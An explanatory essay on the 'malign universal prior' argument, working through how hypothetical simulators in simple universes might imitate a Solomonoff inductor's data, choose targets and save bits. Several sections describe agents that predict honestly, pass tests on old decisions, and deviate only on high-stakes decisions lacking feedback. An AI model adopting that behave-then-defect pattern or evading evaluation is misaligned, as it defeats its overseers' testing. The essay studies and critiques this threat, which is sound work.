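# How simulators trying to manipulate the universal prior would choose which inductors to target

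## Predicting with all programs, and what simulators must choose

Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is an idealized method for predicting a sequence of data. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages over what those programs print next. No computer can carry it out exactly, because no algorithm can determine what every program will eventually print, but theorists use it as a standard for judging practical prediction methods.

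Some of those programs compute entire universes, some of which might have inhabitants. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argued in a 2016 essay, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that such inhabitants could deliberately influence the predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restated the argument and added worked examples. To have any effect, the inhabitants would need to imitate the data of a predictor they can never observe. They would therefore have to work out by reasoning alone which predictor to target and what its data look like.

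### The universal prior

The weights that Solomonoff induction starts from form the *universal prior*, also known as the Solomonoff prior. An *inductor* is any agent or system that predicts its data with this prior, exactly or approximately. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who has developed much of the theory, gives the formula for a string of bits x; Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, writes it in essentially this form:

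M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. The sum counts a program only as far as the instructions it needs to print x, so adding junk at the end doesn't create more entries. The *universal machine* is the programming language that runs the programs and that the inductor uses to measure their length.

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* starts by supposing that someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for every bit and then runs it. A particular ten-bit program turns up with probability 1/1,024, and each further bit halves that probability, which is why the weights are powers of two. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x.

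After seeing data x, the inductor predicts that the next bit is 0 with probability M(x0)/M(x). Xu uses the string 0101 as an example, which we can work through using a toy language with only four programs.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeat 01 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 010101… |
| B: print 0 forever | 2 bits | 1/4 | 000000… |
| C: repeat 01011 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 010110… |
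| D: print 0101, then 1 forever | 6 bits | 1/64 | 010111… |

Before any data arrive, B is the heaviest program. The first bit, 0, fits all four programs. The second bit, 1, rules out B, whose output does not begin with 01, so B contributes nothing to M(01) or to the value for any longer string that begins with 01. After 0101, A, C and D remain, with a combined weight of 11/64. A prints 0 next and has 8/11 of that weight, while C and D print 1 and have the other 3/11. The inductor therefore gives 0 a probability of about 73 per cent. If the fifth bit is 1, A is ruled out too, and the next prediction depends on C and D, weighted two to one.

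While A and C both fit the data, their relative weight never changes. A is two bits shorter, so it stays four times as heavy through the first four bits, and only the fifth, on which they differ, eliminates one of them. Two programs whose outputs agreed for four billion bits would keep their original odds throughout, because data can only separate programs that predict it differently. A hypothesis's *description length* is the length of the program that states it, and differences in description length convert directly into odds. A ten-bit difference is a factor of about a thousand, and a twenty-bit difference about a million.

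Bits can also account for chance. A program can include the results of coin tosses in its own text, which adds one bit per toss. Hutter notes that adding up deterministic programs in this way gives the same result, within a constant factor, as averaging over hypotheses that assign probabilities. A hypothesis that assigns the observed data a probability of 1/1,000 is penalized by about ten bits relative to one that predicted the data with certainty.

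All these lengths depend on the universal machine. Changing the machine alters description lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string, and Hutter regards that number as reasonable for natural machines. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) sees the choice of language as the big problem for priors of this kind. He argues that the ideal language would match the structure of nature, but nobody knows that language, and any other choice is arbitrary. The differences between languages can be large. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule, and Xu reports programs for it that range from 6 bytes in one language to 96 in another. The difference is 90 bytes, or 720 bits, so one inductor could give that universe 2^720 times as much weight as another does.

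The method is attractive because its total error is bounded. Suppose a computable process generates the data, and define the error on each bit as the amount by which the predicted probability of the actual bit falls short of 1. Hutter shows that the errors over all time add up to at most about 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the data. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total error is at most about 693, however long the inductor runs. But the bound doesn't limit when the errors occur. Hutter points out that after a given number of observations, it guarantees nothing about the next one. An inductor with a low total error can therefore still be badly wrong at a moment that someone else has picked.

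### Programs that compute universes

The universal prior penalizes the length of a program and ignores its running time. A short program that computes for an astronomically long time before it prints anything loses no weight for the delay, and this makes whole universes practical as hypotheses. Xu imagines an inductor whose data record what a certain person types, and lists four kinds of program that would predict the typing:

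1. Simulate the person and the immediate surroundings.
2. Simulate the Earth and read off what that person types.
3. Simulate the whole universe from the beginning of time and read off what that person types.
4. Simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have reason to simulate this one, and print what the person types in their simulation.

Xu suspects that a shorter program can specify the whole universe than the Earth alone, because the universe's initial conditions are simpler. A program that starts from the early universe and applies the laws of physics can generate the detail of the present-day Earth, which a program for the Earth alone would have to encode directly.

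A program that computes a universe produces an enormous history, of which the inductor's data are a tiny part, so the program also needs a rule for reading a string of bits out of that history. This rule, called the *output channel*, adds to the program's length. In the Game of Life it might be the state of one particular cell, sampled at regular intervals, or whether the total number of live cells is odd or even. The third program on Xu's list is the *intended model*, which computes the inductor's real universe and reads the data from the real sensor. Its laws may be short, but its output channel has to single out one keyboard on one planet at one time, and Xu expects that part to be very complicated. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, makes the same point in a review posted under the essay. In her terms, hypotheses about an agent's own observations need "bridge rules" from the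 physical world to those observations, and the fourth kind of program has an advantage because it needs fewer bits for them.

According to the central argument, simple laws can produce life, and life can produce civilizations that understand their universe's laws. Members of such a civilization might notice that a short program computes their universe, and that some short programs also read bits out of it at places they can reach. By arranging matter at those places, they could decide which bits these programs print. If the bits matched the data of an inductor elsewhere, the programs would keep their weight in that inductor's predictions, and the civilization could later change the bits to steer a decision that depends on those predictions. Christiano and Xu call these beings consequentialists, meaning only that they have preferences and act on them. Those who attempt this manipulation can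 more plainly be called *simulators*.

Xu gives an example of how humans could influence the universal prior. One of the programs in the prior computes our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People with a rocket could control its output. But this output channel takes so many bits to describe that the program has almost no weight. A civilization that seriously wanted to influence the prior would look for channels with shorter descriptions.

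One objection is that a program which predicts correctly and then goes wrong must be longer than one which stays correct. Program D in the toy language, for example, has to specify where the pattern breaks. Xu replies that the simulators' program contains no such instruction. It specifies some laws, a starting condition and an output channel, and the inhabitants later form the plan to "be good at predicting, then exert malign influence". The program therefore needs no extra length to encode the switch, but the simulators still lose weight because not every civilization would adopt the plan. If only one in a thousand equally simple universes contained people who did, those universes would have a thousandth of the group's total weight, which Christiano's 2016 essay counts as a penalty of ten bits.

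Xu acknowledges that this may not matter in practice, because the universal prior is so hard to compute. Kosoy disagrees in her review, where she thinks the same pressure would act on any sufficiently powerful AI that favours simple explanations and frames its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations.

### Choosing without feedback

Nothing an inductor does affects the simulators, because in the standard construction the machine never reads back the tape on which it writes its output. The simulators cannot see the inductor's data, tell whether anyone is weighing their universe as a hypothesis, or learn whether a prediction came out as they wanted. Christiano later retold the argument from their side in a comment under Michael Cohen's *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critique of the 2016 essay. His narrator says, "We never get any feedback about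 whether any of this works," and the civilization in the story carries on indefinitely anyway.

By the time an inductor faces a decision worth influencing, it may have recorded billions of bits, and the simulators' output must match all of them, though the simulators cannot see them. An error at position 5,000 eliminates their program, just as the second bit eliminated program B. An otherwise correct string that starts one place late, or has its 0s and 1s swapped, will fail almost at once. Random noise in the sensor is less of an obstacle, because the intended model cannot predict it either. If the simulators give the noise its correct probabilities, each truly unpredictable bit halves the weight of both their program and the intended model.

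A deviation can matter only after this match. Suppose the simulators' program is three bits shorter than the intended model and no other hypothesis has much weight. The odds stay at eight to one in favor of the simulators' program as long as the two agree on the data. At the bit that determines the decision, the simulators output 1 where the real sensor is about to deliver 0, and the inductor gives 1 a probability of eight ninths. If the sensor then delivers 0, their program is ruled out, but its prediction has already influenced the decision. The simulators can do this only once to that inductor, so they have strong reason to wait for a decision that is worth losing their influence over its later predictions.

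The simulators must therefore choose whose data to imitate. A channel carries one string, and inductors with different data need different strings. Xu adds a mathematical reason why no single policy could serve all inductors. No method of prediction beats the universal prior across all possible sequences, so simulators who gain weight with some inductors must lose it with others. It makes sense for them to lose weight in universes without life or resources, and to favor inductors that use the universal prior for important decisions, preferably with a universal machine in which the simulators' own universe has a short description. A *target* is an inductor, at one particular decision, whose data the simulators have set out to imitate. In Christiano's account, the simulators weight possible targets by importance, among other things.

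A target's string is harder to reproduce than its surroundings. Two cameras facing the same scene can yield quite different bits, depending on the order in which each records its pixels, how it compresses them, and whether it puts a time stamp before every frame. These conventions make up the *observation format*, and simulators who reconstruct the scene perfectly but guess the format wrong will output the wrong string. The civilization in Christiano's story therefore studies how others connect their models to their sensors, as well as how they define their priors and which decisions they face.

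Christiano treats where to write the string as a separate choice. The simulators cannot discover which output channel a given program uses, so they can at best estimate which channels are simplest and concentrate on those they can control. They cannot control most channels. Many will have output a large number of bits before anyone existed to influence them, and because a program's output must match the data exactly, those bits have almost certainly ruled the program out already.

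Simulators must also decide how to divide their effort among targets. They can write on several channels at once, with a different target's data on each, or they can pick one target at random and commit to it. A random choice loses more bits the more targets it includes. Christiano estimates that a civilization which makes the attempt with a probability of only 1 per cent loses about seven bits. Similarly, an even draw among 1,024 targets gives the simulators ten bits less weight with each than they would have with a single chosen target, though choosing a single target would give them no weight with the other 1,023. Whether a loss of ten bits matters much depends on how many bits the intended model needs to pick out one sensor in its own universe.

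## A camera whose predictions steer an important decision

Christiano's 2016 essay examines a case in which the intended model needs many bits to pick out its sensor. In this case, people in 2020 build a camera for their AI, record a sequence of bits from it, and use the universal prior to predict how the sequence continues. They base economically significant decisions on the predictions.

The camera's data are not a natural sequence from the standpoint of fundamental physics. The intended model has to specify how the camera turns light into bits, how it fits into the physical world, how it moves through space and where it is. Christiano remarks that even picking out the Earth among the planets takes some complexity, and a particular sensor takes far more. Picking out one of N equally accessible things takes log₂ N bits, so a program would need about 80 bits to specify one planet among 10^24,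 and more to specify a continent, a room or a date.

Christiano expects the total to be much smaller than the length of existing compression programs, but still large enough to leave "room for improvement". That room exists because people use this camera to make an important decision. Very few places in a universe hold a sensor, and very few sensors supply an inductor whose predictions affect large sums of money. A program that points to the camera directly has to distinguish it from every other place, while simulators who consider only the data behind important decisions have a much shorter list to choose from.

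### The data behind important decisions

Christiano states the idea with two probability distributions over sequences. He fixes one programming language and writes p for the universal prior in that language. Then he considers every place, in any universe, where a civilization uses p to do something important. The sequences that those inductors receive, weighted by the importance of the decisions, make up the distribution q:

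q(x) = (importance of the decisions that anyone makes with p after observing x) / (importance of all decisions that anyone makes with p)

Suppose only three cameras, A, B and C, supply inductors of this kind, and the decision that depends on predicting A is twice as important as the one for B or C. If the cameras record three different sequences, q gives A's sequence a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. It gives no weight to sequences that nobody uses for a decision, although p gives some weight to all of them.

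Simulators who imitate q pick a camera at random with these probabilities and write its sequence on their output channel. Each channel carries only one string, but if, by weight, half of the civilizations in the prior choose A and a quarter each choose B and C, their programs together make the same predictions as a single hypothesis that uses q.

Christiano admits that the real weighting would be more complicated. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist quotes a passage in which Christiano has the simulators weight each place by "something like their importance to us" and multiply by the share of its prior that the inductor gives to their universe and channel. A less important target can therefore get more of their attention, since an inductor that gives their program almost no weight will hardly respond to anything it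 prints. Suppose one inductor gives the program a weight of 2^(−30), and a second gives it only 2^(−50) but makes a decision a thousand times as important. The first still gets about 1,049 times as much of the simulators' attention as the second.

### Why imitating q pays on average

The case for imitating q depends on a property of the *log score*, which is the logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to the sequence that occurred. In base 2, a probability of 1/2 scores −1 and a probability of 1/4 scores −2. Higher is better, and 0 is perfect. The averages in this table weight A's sequence by 1/2 and each of the others by 1/4, as q does.

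| Probabilities for A, B, C | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 (q itself) | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1.585 | −1.585 | −1.585 | −1.585 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.322 | −3.322 | −3.322 | −1.822 |

The uniform guess does better than q on B and C, and the lopsided guess does better on A, but both do worse on average. In fact nothing can do better on average. Let a predictor give the three sequences the probabilities a, b and c. Its average score minus q's is

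½ log₂(2a) + ¼ log₂(4b) + ¼ log₂(4c)

The natural logarithm of any positive number t is at most t − 1, with equality only when t is 1. In natural logarithms, the difference is therefore at most ½(2a − 1) + ¼(4b − 1) + ¼(4c − 1), which simplifies to a + b + c − 1. The probabilities a, b and c add up to at most 1, so the difference is never positive. It is zero only when 2a, 4b and 4c all equal 1, which makes the predictor identical to q. The same steps work for any number of sequences.

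Suppose that simulators who imitate q start with total weight w in the prior p. After an inductor observes x, their weight is w × q(x)/p(x), so its logarithm has changed by q's log score on x minus p's. On average, p's log score cannot exceed q's, so the average change is zero or positive. Christiano concludes that the logarithm of the simulators' weight cannot fall as data come in, averaged over all the places where someone uses p for an important decision.

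The conclusion holds only for simulators who get q right and control the string their program prints. A civilization that treated the three cameras as equally important would fall short of q by 0.085 bits on average, a loss it could easily tolerate. One that overlooked camera C would lose all its weight with C's inductor as soon as C's data differed from the other two sequences.

### What the average leaves open for one inductor

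We can't tell from this argument what happens at any particular camera. Compared with the uniform guess, simulators who imitate q gain 0.585 bits at camera A and lose 0.415 bits at each of B and C. The average is positive only because A has as much weight as B and C combined.

A program that prints only B's sequence is a more serious rival. It scores 0 at camera B, where q scores −2, so it beats the simulators there by two bits. The data at A and C rule it out, but that doesn't matter to the people who own camera B. In general, when an inductor's data have probability q(x), simulators who imitate q trail a program that predicts the data with certainty by log₂(1/q(x)) bits. For an inductor that accounts for a billionth of the total importance, they trail by about 30 bits.

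The intended model for camera B is a program of this specialized kind, so it is longer by the bits needed to point to camera B. The simulators instead use bits to spread their predictions over A, B and C. The owners of the 2020 camera therefore learn little from the average. They would have to compare the two numbers of bits for their own camera to find out whether the simulators outweigh the intended model in their inductor.

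### What the simulators save

The simulators save more bits the further they can narrow the list of targets. In this example, the camera's universe contains 2^100 places from which a program could read a string, all equally hard to specify.

| Places left on the list | Number | Bits to pick one |
|---|---|---|
| Every place in the universe | 2^100 | 100 |
| Sensors whose data an inductor predicts | 2^60 | 60 |
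| Sensors behind an important decision | 2^50 | 50 |
| Sensors behind an important decision by an inductor with a suitable universal machine | 2^30 | 30 |

The intended model needs 100 bits to find the camera. Simulators who spread their effort evenly over the last row need 30. This gain of 70 bits is the *anthropic update*, which the simulators get by considering only data that someone feeds to an inductor of a certain kind for an important decision. The numbers of places and sensors are invented, but the last two steps follow guesses in Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Xu supposes that perhaps one in 1,000 decisions made with the universal prior is important, or 10 bits, and calls this conservative. For the machine, Xu suggests between one in a million and one in a billion, or 20 to 30 bits. The table uses one in a million.

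The machine matters because the simulators' universe may have a short description in one language and a long one in another. Christiano imagines a civilization that has worked out its physics completely, tries writing it down in many languages and concentrates on inductors that use the languages where the description is short. In his later retelling from the simulators' side, all of their physics fits in a Turing machine with only 22 states. They see nothing philosophically deep about Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, so they take this as a clue that their universe might be a hypothesis in somebody's universal prior. They have also simulated many other civilizations and estimate that perhaps one in a million defines its prior with something equivalent to a Turing machine, which is the lower end of Xu's range.

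The camera can be a target without any particular civilization favoring it. Xu compares the argument to an existence claim, because it requires only that some universe with interested inhabitants be simple relative to the other programs that predict equally well. Whatever language the camera's inductor uses, some universes have shorter descriptions in it than others. If the shortest ones with life contain simulators, those simulators have reason to look for inductors that use that language. The language's rarity helps them by shortening their list of targets, but it also leaves them fewer decisions to influence, and at some point the gain may be too small to justify the attempt.

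Languages don't divide neatly into suitable and unsuitable ones. Xu describes a perverse version of Python in which the computer deletes every letter or digit outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to type Python's "exec" command with each letter repeated ten times, then put an ordinary Python program between quotation marks, which adds 44 characters. Xu uses the example to show that the shortest route to a result may run through another language, but it also bears on the choice of targets. The simulators' program and the intended model would both need this wrapper, so the difference between their lengths would stay about the same as in ordinary Python. Simulators who target inductors that use Python could therefore target users of this version too, which would make their list of targets longer and their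 saving smaller.

The simulators keep the saving from the machine even if they give the camera's universe little attention. Simulators whose universe is short in the inductor's language will probably also use that language to judge which other universes deserve their attention, and the camera's universe may be long in it. But the intended model has to state the laws of the camera's universe in the same language, so it incurs the same loss and the two cancel. The intended model must still pick out an important prediction from all the places in the universe, and then one by an inductor with this machine from all the important predictions. The simulators already did both when they decided what to look for.

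These savings have to make up for the small share of the prior that simulators start with. Christiano finds it plausible that simulators who try to imitate q start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior's weight, once programs that do nothing interesting are set aside. That is a penalty of at most 20 to 30 bits. Xu's range for the machine is also 20 to 30 bits, but it measures the share of universes whose inductors use a suitable machine. Subtracting Christiano's penalty from the 30 to 40 bits that Xu's two guesses save puts the simulators somewhere between level with the intended model and 20 bits ahead. The table's 40 bits from ignoring places where no inductor has a sensor would add to that, but Xu gives no separate number for this step.

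All of these numbers are guesses, since we have no data on inductors in other universes. Xu introduces the figure for the machine with "I am not sure". An error by a factor of 1,000 in any of these numbers shifts the result by about ten bits.

Xu also gives a much larger number, which shouldn't be added to this sum. By the time an inductor's predictions steer an important decision, its observations imply that it exists in a universe with observers who developed the universal prior and use a certain machine, and that a lot depends on the outcome. Xu puts this at a megabyte or more of raw information, about eight million bits, and concedes that the estimate has some "cart-horse issues". But a large file can have a short description, and the simulators can never save more bits than the intended model needs to locate its sensor. If that takes a few thousand bits, the anthropic update cannot save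 millions.

### Whether importance and machine choice are independent

We can add 10 bits for importance to 20 or 30 bits for the machine only if the two are independent. Suppose there are a billion decisions, of which a million are important and 1,000 involve a suitable machine. If the features are independent, we should expect only one decision to have both, and simulators who concentrate on it save 30 bits. But if all 1,000 decisions with a suitable machine are important, the simulators have 1,000 targets and save only 20 bits, which they would have saved by looking at the machine alone.

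Such an overlap seems quite likely, because people who build an inductor for a decision with enormous stakes would probably choose its language with care, and many might settle on the same few well-studied languages. Simulators whose universes are short in those languages would find the important decisions clustered there. The opposite could also happen if the owners of inductors took precautions, such as randomizing the universal machine, only for the decisions that matter most. Important decisions would then be less likely than others to involve a machine that the simulators could predict.

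We can't tell from Xu's figures which of these cases holds, because each figure describes one feature by itself. The simulators' saving depends on how many decisions have both features. With one in 1,000 for importance and one in a million for the machine, the saving is 30 bits only if the two features are independent. The same overlap could reduce the saving at the other end of Xu's range from 40 bits to 30.

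### Decisions on which feedback comes too late

Even a large head start is of limited use against an inductor that keeps learning from its mistakes, as the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The total error of Solomonoff induction is bounded in any computable world, so simulators who want to keep their weight in the long run must output the truth, whichever inductors they specialize in. Wentworth inferred that the problem must go away if people give the inductor enough data before asking it for anything, though nobody can compute how much is enough.

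The simulators' head start over the intended model limits how many times they can mislead the inductor. Suppose the simulators together outweigh the intended model by 100 bits and no other hypothesis matters. At some decision, all but 1/1,024 of them by weight predict the wrong bit, and the inductor becomes about 99.9 per cent confident in the wrong answer. When the sensor delivers the right bit, only the remaining 1/1,024 survive, and the lead shrinks to 90 bits. The simulators can do this about ten times before the intended model catches up. Such a limit also exists without the infinite idealization. A comment under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a 2025 post by Cole Wyeth, describes an inductor that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Measured in bits, its mistakes exceed those of any efficient predictor within those limits by at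 most that predictor's description length.

Ten errors are enough to do harm if the first one is irreversible. Christiano replied to Wentworth that simulators can still do harm if people cannot get feedback on some important decisions and the simulators can recognize which ones. The simulators can then predict honestly everywhere else and deviate only on those decisions. Christiano agreed that the simulators' influence would not be important if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe.

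The camera's owners might use its predictions to decide whether to build a factory. If they spend the money tomorrow based on a ten-year forecast, any footage that refutes the forecast will arrive too late to help. If they decide not to build because of the forecast, the camera will never show how the factory would have done. The owners might also make hundreds of smaller decisions using predictions that the next day's footage can check. The simulators have to get all of those predictions right to keep enough weight to influence the factory decision.

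Lack of timely feedback therefore narrows the choice of moment more than the choice of camera. It could also save the simulators a few bits. For example, if one in eight important decisions lacked timely feedback, they would save three bits by ignoring the rest. But people often call a decision important because they can't reverse it, so Xu's one in 1,000 may already include much of this saving.

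Wentworth liked Christiano's emphasis on feedback but thought feedback matters as information. If people can tell which answer is right, they can assemble training data that eliminate the simulators before the inductor is put to use, so he did not see catastrophes as central. Christiano answered that people also have to find the cases on which the simulators would deviate. They might search for those cases beforehand or correct errors as they occur, but if the search fails and a single error is catastrophic, they may not survive the first one. Christiano's answer seems right for the factory. Its owners could test the inductor on old decisions with known outcomes, but simulators who could tell an old decision from the new one would answer the old ones correctly and deviate only on the new one.

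Wentworth also noted that the long-run guarantee assumes a computable world whose behavior doesn't depend on the inductor's predictions. This assumption fails once the camera's owners act on a forecast, because a factory changes what the camera records. Wentworth expected that better ways of handling such loops between predictions and the world would make the problem of simulators disappear. Christiano could not see how, since a predictor that handled them properly would still face decisions without feedback. But he also thought the problem was unlikely to be very important in realistic cases, because it arises only when a system is much weaker than the agents inside its own hypotheses, and designers have other reasons to avoid building such a system.

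### What a string means to the inductor that uses it

Phil Goetz, commenting on Xu's essay, doubted that anyone could use the universal prior to target a decision. A string has no meaning until somebody applies it to a problem and chooses how to represent that problem in bits, so it seemed senseless to Goetz to try to influence a string's probability without knowing how anyone would interpret it. Goetz's example was using the prior to check a random number generator on 64-bit strings. Few programs that compute a universe with life would print just 64 bits, and it is hard to see what the inhabitants would gain by biasing the check. Goetz asked for a single application in which the argument would matter.

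Xu replied that the simulators do know how the string will be interpreted, because they model the decisions that people make with the prior. The application could be any decision that controls substantial resources. Xu's examples include judging the effects of running various programs, of blowing up planets and of interfering with alien life.

Goetz is right about the random number generator. Nothing important depends on it, so it contributes almost nothing to q. Its strings are also too short to identify their source. There are only about 1.8 × 10^19 strings of 64 bits, and in a large enough collection of universes, inductors with unrelated purposes will often receive the same one. A 1 in the next position might mean "build the factory" to one of them and "the generator is faulty" to another, so simulators who favored 1 would not know what they were causing. But hardly any two inductors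 will share a billion-bit camera record unless their circumstances are nearly identical, and simulators who know where the record comes from can work out what its next bits will mean to the people who rely on them.

Unimportant decisions may not be entirely safe either. Xu speculates that some civilizations might value good predictions for their own sake, concentrate on inductors whose machines favor them, and outperform other programs in the long run. Xu isn't sure that this would do any harm, although such civilizations might want to make the inductor's universe more predictable. Simulators who want something else gain from imitating q only if they can find the important decisions and the records behind them. Nostalgebraist doubts that they could, mainly because no program can compute the universal prior exactly.

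## Finding targets by simulating other universes

Simulators who can't observe any inductor might still simulate other universes and look for inductors inside them. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth calls the two sides of such a search Predictoria, a universe where someone predicts data with the universal prior, and Adversaria, a simple universe whose inhabitants want to influence those predictions. The Adversarians simulate many other universes, follow the people who make important decisions there, and change the simulated events right after a decision.

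Until the Adversarians intervene, two programs fit the data of an inductor in Predictoria. One computes Predictoria and reads the real sensor, while the other computes Adversaria, including its simulation of Predictoria, and reads the simulated sensor.

### What Wyeth now grants

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument for two reasons. He thought the universal prior was the right way to weigh evidence, so if it assigned Adversaria substantial probability, we should too, and this would not be an attack. He also thought that predicting through Adversaria saved no bits, because its inhabitants would have to pick out the right planet in Predictoria, which the intended model also has to specify.

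He changed his mind "somewhat" after conversations at a conference, especially with Sam Eisenstat. He now thinks the universal prior is flawed because it has no built-in expectation that its user is part of the universe. We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe must run on a physical object inside it. Solomonoff induction doesn't start with that knowledge, so under its prior the data might come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The intended model therefore needs bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. Adversarians don't need those bits because they were never interested in places like stars or dust clouds.

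Wyeth doubts that this saves the simulators many bits. Adversaria's laws produce intelligent life, so a program that already contains those laws needs few extra bits to describe intelligence, and a description of intelligence makes the planet easy to find. But a program for Predictoria could also compute Adversaria to get an example of intelligence, then search Predictoria for something similar. Finding the planet therefore can't take many more bits than stating Adversaria's laws. This limit applies only to the bits for finding intelligent life. The simulators also save bits by favoring important decisions and suitable languages.

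Wyeth's post quotes a reply from Wei Dai, who thinks that simulations could outweigh the original by their number. Dai supposes that both universes have the same laws and that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. If pointing to one simulation takes about as many bits as pointing to the real Predictoria, each simulation has about the same weight as the original, and together they have a trillion times as much, an advantage of about 40 bits. But a trillion simulations in a universe with a trillion times as many places to look would have no advantage, since each pointer would be 40 bits longer. The advantage therefore depends on the share of Adversaria that the simulations fill, and the Adversarians have to use matter and energy to fill it.

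Dai also suggests that the Adversarians could stop a simulation some time after interfering with it and restart it from an untouched copy. Their weight then wouldn't shrink as Predictoria went on observing no interference. Wyeth answers that the hypothesis must also specify when the interference comes. Moments worth interfering with have short descriptions, and only a limited number of moments can have them. About two million programs are 20 bits long or shorter, so in a record with a billion moments, at most about 0.2 per cent can have descriptions that short. Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind, although Wyeth concedes that this could take many years and that the worry would be greatest around important moments.

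Wyeth still has several other reservations. Life in Adversaria has to evolve, because the bits needed to specify intelligence directly could be used to point to the predictor instead. It probably has to appear early, since a very late time may take many bits to specify. It has to care a great deal about universes it can never visit, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. It also needs a lot of computing power, and possibly an agreement with other civilizations that have the same plan. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", though he no longer finds an obvious logical flaw in the argument.

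### Sampling inductors from simulated histories

Wyeth's Adversarians leave the data inside the simulation, where a program has to find them. In Christiano's version, the simulators copy the data to an output channel that is easier to describe, so one simulation is enough to produce a string. The search for a string to copy would go roughly like this:

1. Pick a universe that the simulators care about and run its history.
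2. Find every place where a civilization applies Solomonoff induction. Record the language it uses, the decision it faces and the exact data it feeds in.
3. Discard the cases where nothing important depends on the prediction.
4. Score each remaining case by multiplying the value of influencing the decision by the prior weight that the inductor's language gives to the simulators' universe.
5. Keep each case with a probability proportional to its score, and write the data of a surviving case on an output channel.

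This is *rejection sampling*, a standard technique in statistics. If you can't sample directly from the distribution you want, you sample from an easier one and discard candidates at rates that correct for the difference. Suppose three kinds of inductor survive the third step and turn up equally often.

| Inductor | Value of influence | Prior weight of the simulators' universe | Score | Chance of keeping it |
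|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2^(−20) | 2^(−20) | 1 |
| B | 8 | 2^(−24) | 2^(−21) | 1/2 |
| C | 64 | 2^(−30) | 2^(−24) | 1/16 |

Among the cases the simulators keep, 64 per cent are of kind A, 32 per cent of kind B and 4 per cent of kind C. The simulators only had to recognize inductors and score them, without writing down a formula for the whole distribution.

If Xu's guesses for importance and language are right, and the two are independent, the simulators have to examine about a billion cases for each one that passes both tests. Narrowing their list by that same factor of a billion saves them 30 bits over the intended model. In a blind search, each bit they save this way doubles the number of candidates they have to examine.

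The simulators also have to run the right universe. If Predictoria takes 100 bits to specify and the simulators choose universes by tossing a coin for each bit of a program, they will find it about once in 2^100 (roughly 10^30) attempts. This is why Wyeth wants Predictoria to be simple as well as computable. Simulators who can't run that many programs can still choose a few universes at random, but most of these simulators will miss Predictoria.

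### What statistics can supply

Christiano thinks that literal rejection sampling would probably take too much computation. He imagines the simulators instead spending billions of years studying the problem scientifically. They would run many historical simulations to learn how civilizations typically set up and use their inductors.

Vanessa Kosoy calls a theory of this kind "metacosmology" in her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. It describes which universes with simple laws produce intelligent life, and what minds and civilizations tend to arise there. In her story, the inductor uses the theory to guess who might be simulating it, but simulators could also use it to learn about inductors. Kosoy's inductor can't predict events in another universe in detail, so it only estimates some statistics across all of them.

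Simulators could learn from such statistics that many civilizations build cameras, that most compress the images, and that one in a million measures programs with Turing machines, but not what a particular camera recorded. Suppose that the record is a billion bits long, that the intended model predicts every bit, and that the simulators start 20 bits ahead, the upper end of the result from Xu's and Christiano's guesses. To keep their lead, the simulators must lose fewer than 20 bits in total, or one bit for every 50 million they predict. They would have to give the correct bit a probability of about 99.9999986 per cent on average. Even a remarkably good statistical model that compressed the record to a hundredth of its length would lose ten million bits.

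Real randomness in Predictoria doesn't add to this loss, since the intended model can't predict it any better. The loss comes from the part of the record that follows from the laws and the past, which statistics only approximates but the intended model predicts exactly by running the universe.

Simulators could use statistics to decide which universes to simulate exactly. For example, they might learn to recognize early that a universe will stay lifeless and abandon it before it has used much computing time. But against an inductor that really runs every program, they still need an exact history. Christiano conceded this in a 2018 discussion, saying that the hardest part was probably the cases in which an exact historical simulation predicts much better and takes a lot of computation, rather than the search. He allowed that the actual universal prior, given real data, could turn out to be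 harmless for this reason.

He did not think that this would protect agents who merely try to reason as the universal prior would. Such an agent can't run its own universe from the beginning of time to check whether the laws lead to exactly this photograph. It can only judge whether the photograph looks like something those laws would produce, and it judges the simulators' hypothesis in the same way. In her discussion with Christiano under Xu's essay, Kosoy similarly says that the inductor reasons about what its attackers would do rather than literally simulating them. A rough history could therefore be good enough to influence such an agent, even though an inductor that actually ran the simulators' hypothesis would rule it out within the first few thousand bits.

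### The simulators' bill

Since the universal prior ignores running time, the simulators' program loses no weight even if they spend a billion billion years on research before they write their first bit. The program only has to specify when to start reading. Some late times, such as 10^1000, take few bits to specify, though most numbers of that size have no short description.

The simulators themselves do have to consider how much computation they use, because their matter and energy are limited. Xu points out that they could use the same computers for things they value, and thinks the search might take so much computation that they would choose not to do it. A participant in the 2018 discussion made the same objection to Christiano, suggesting that the simulators might prefer to simulate happy copies of themselves. The participant argued that an enormous effort would gain them only a tiny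 influence, since they would be competing with many other civilizations that want different things.

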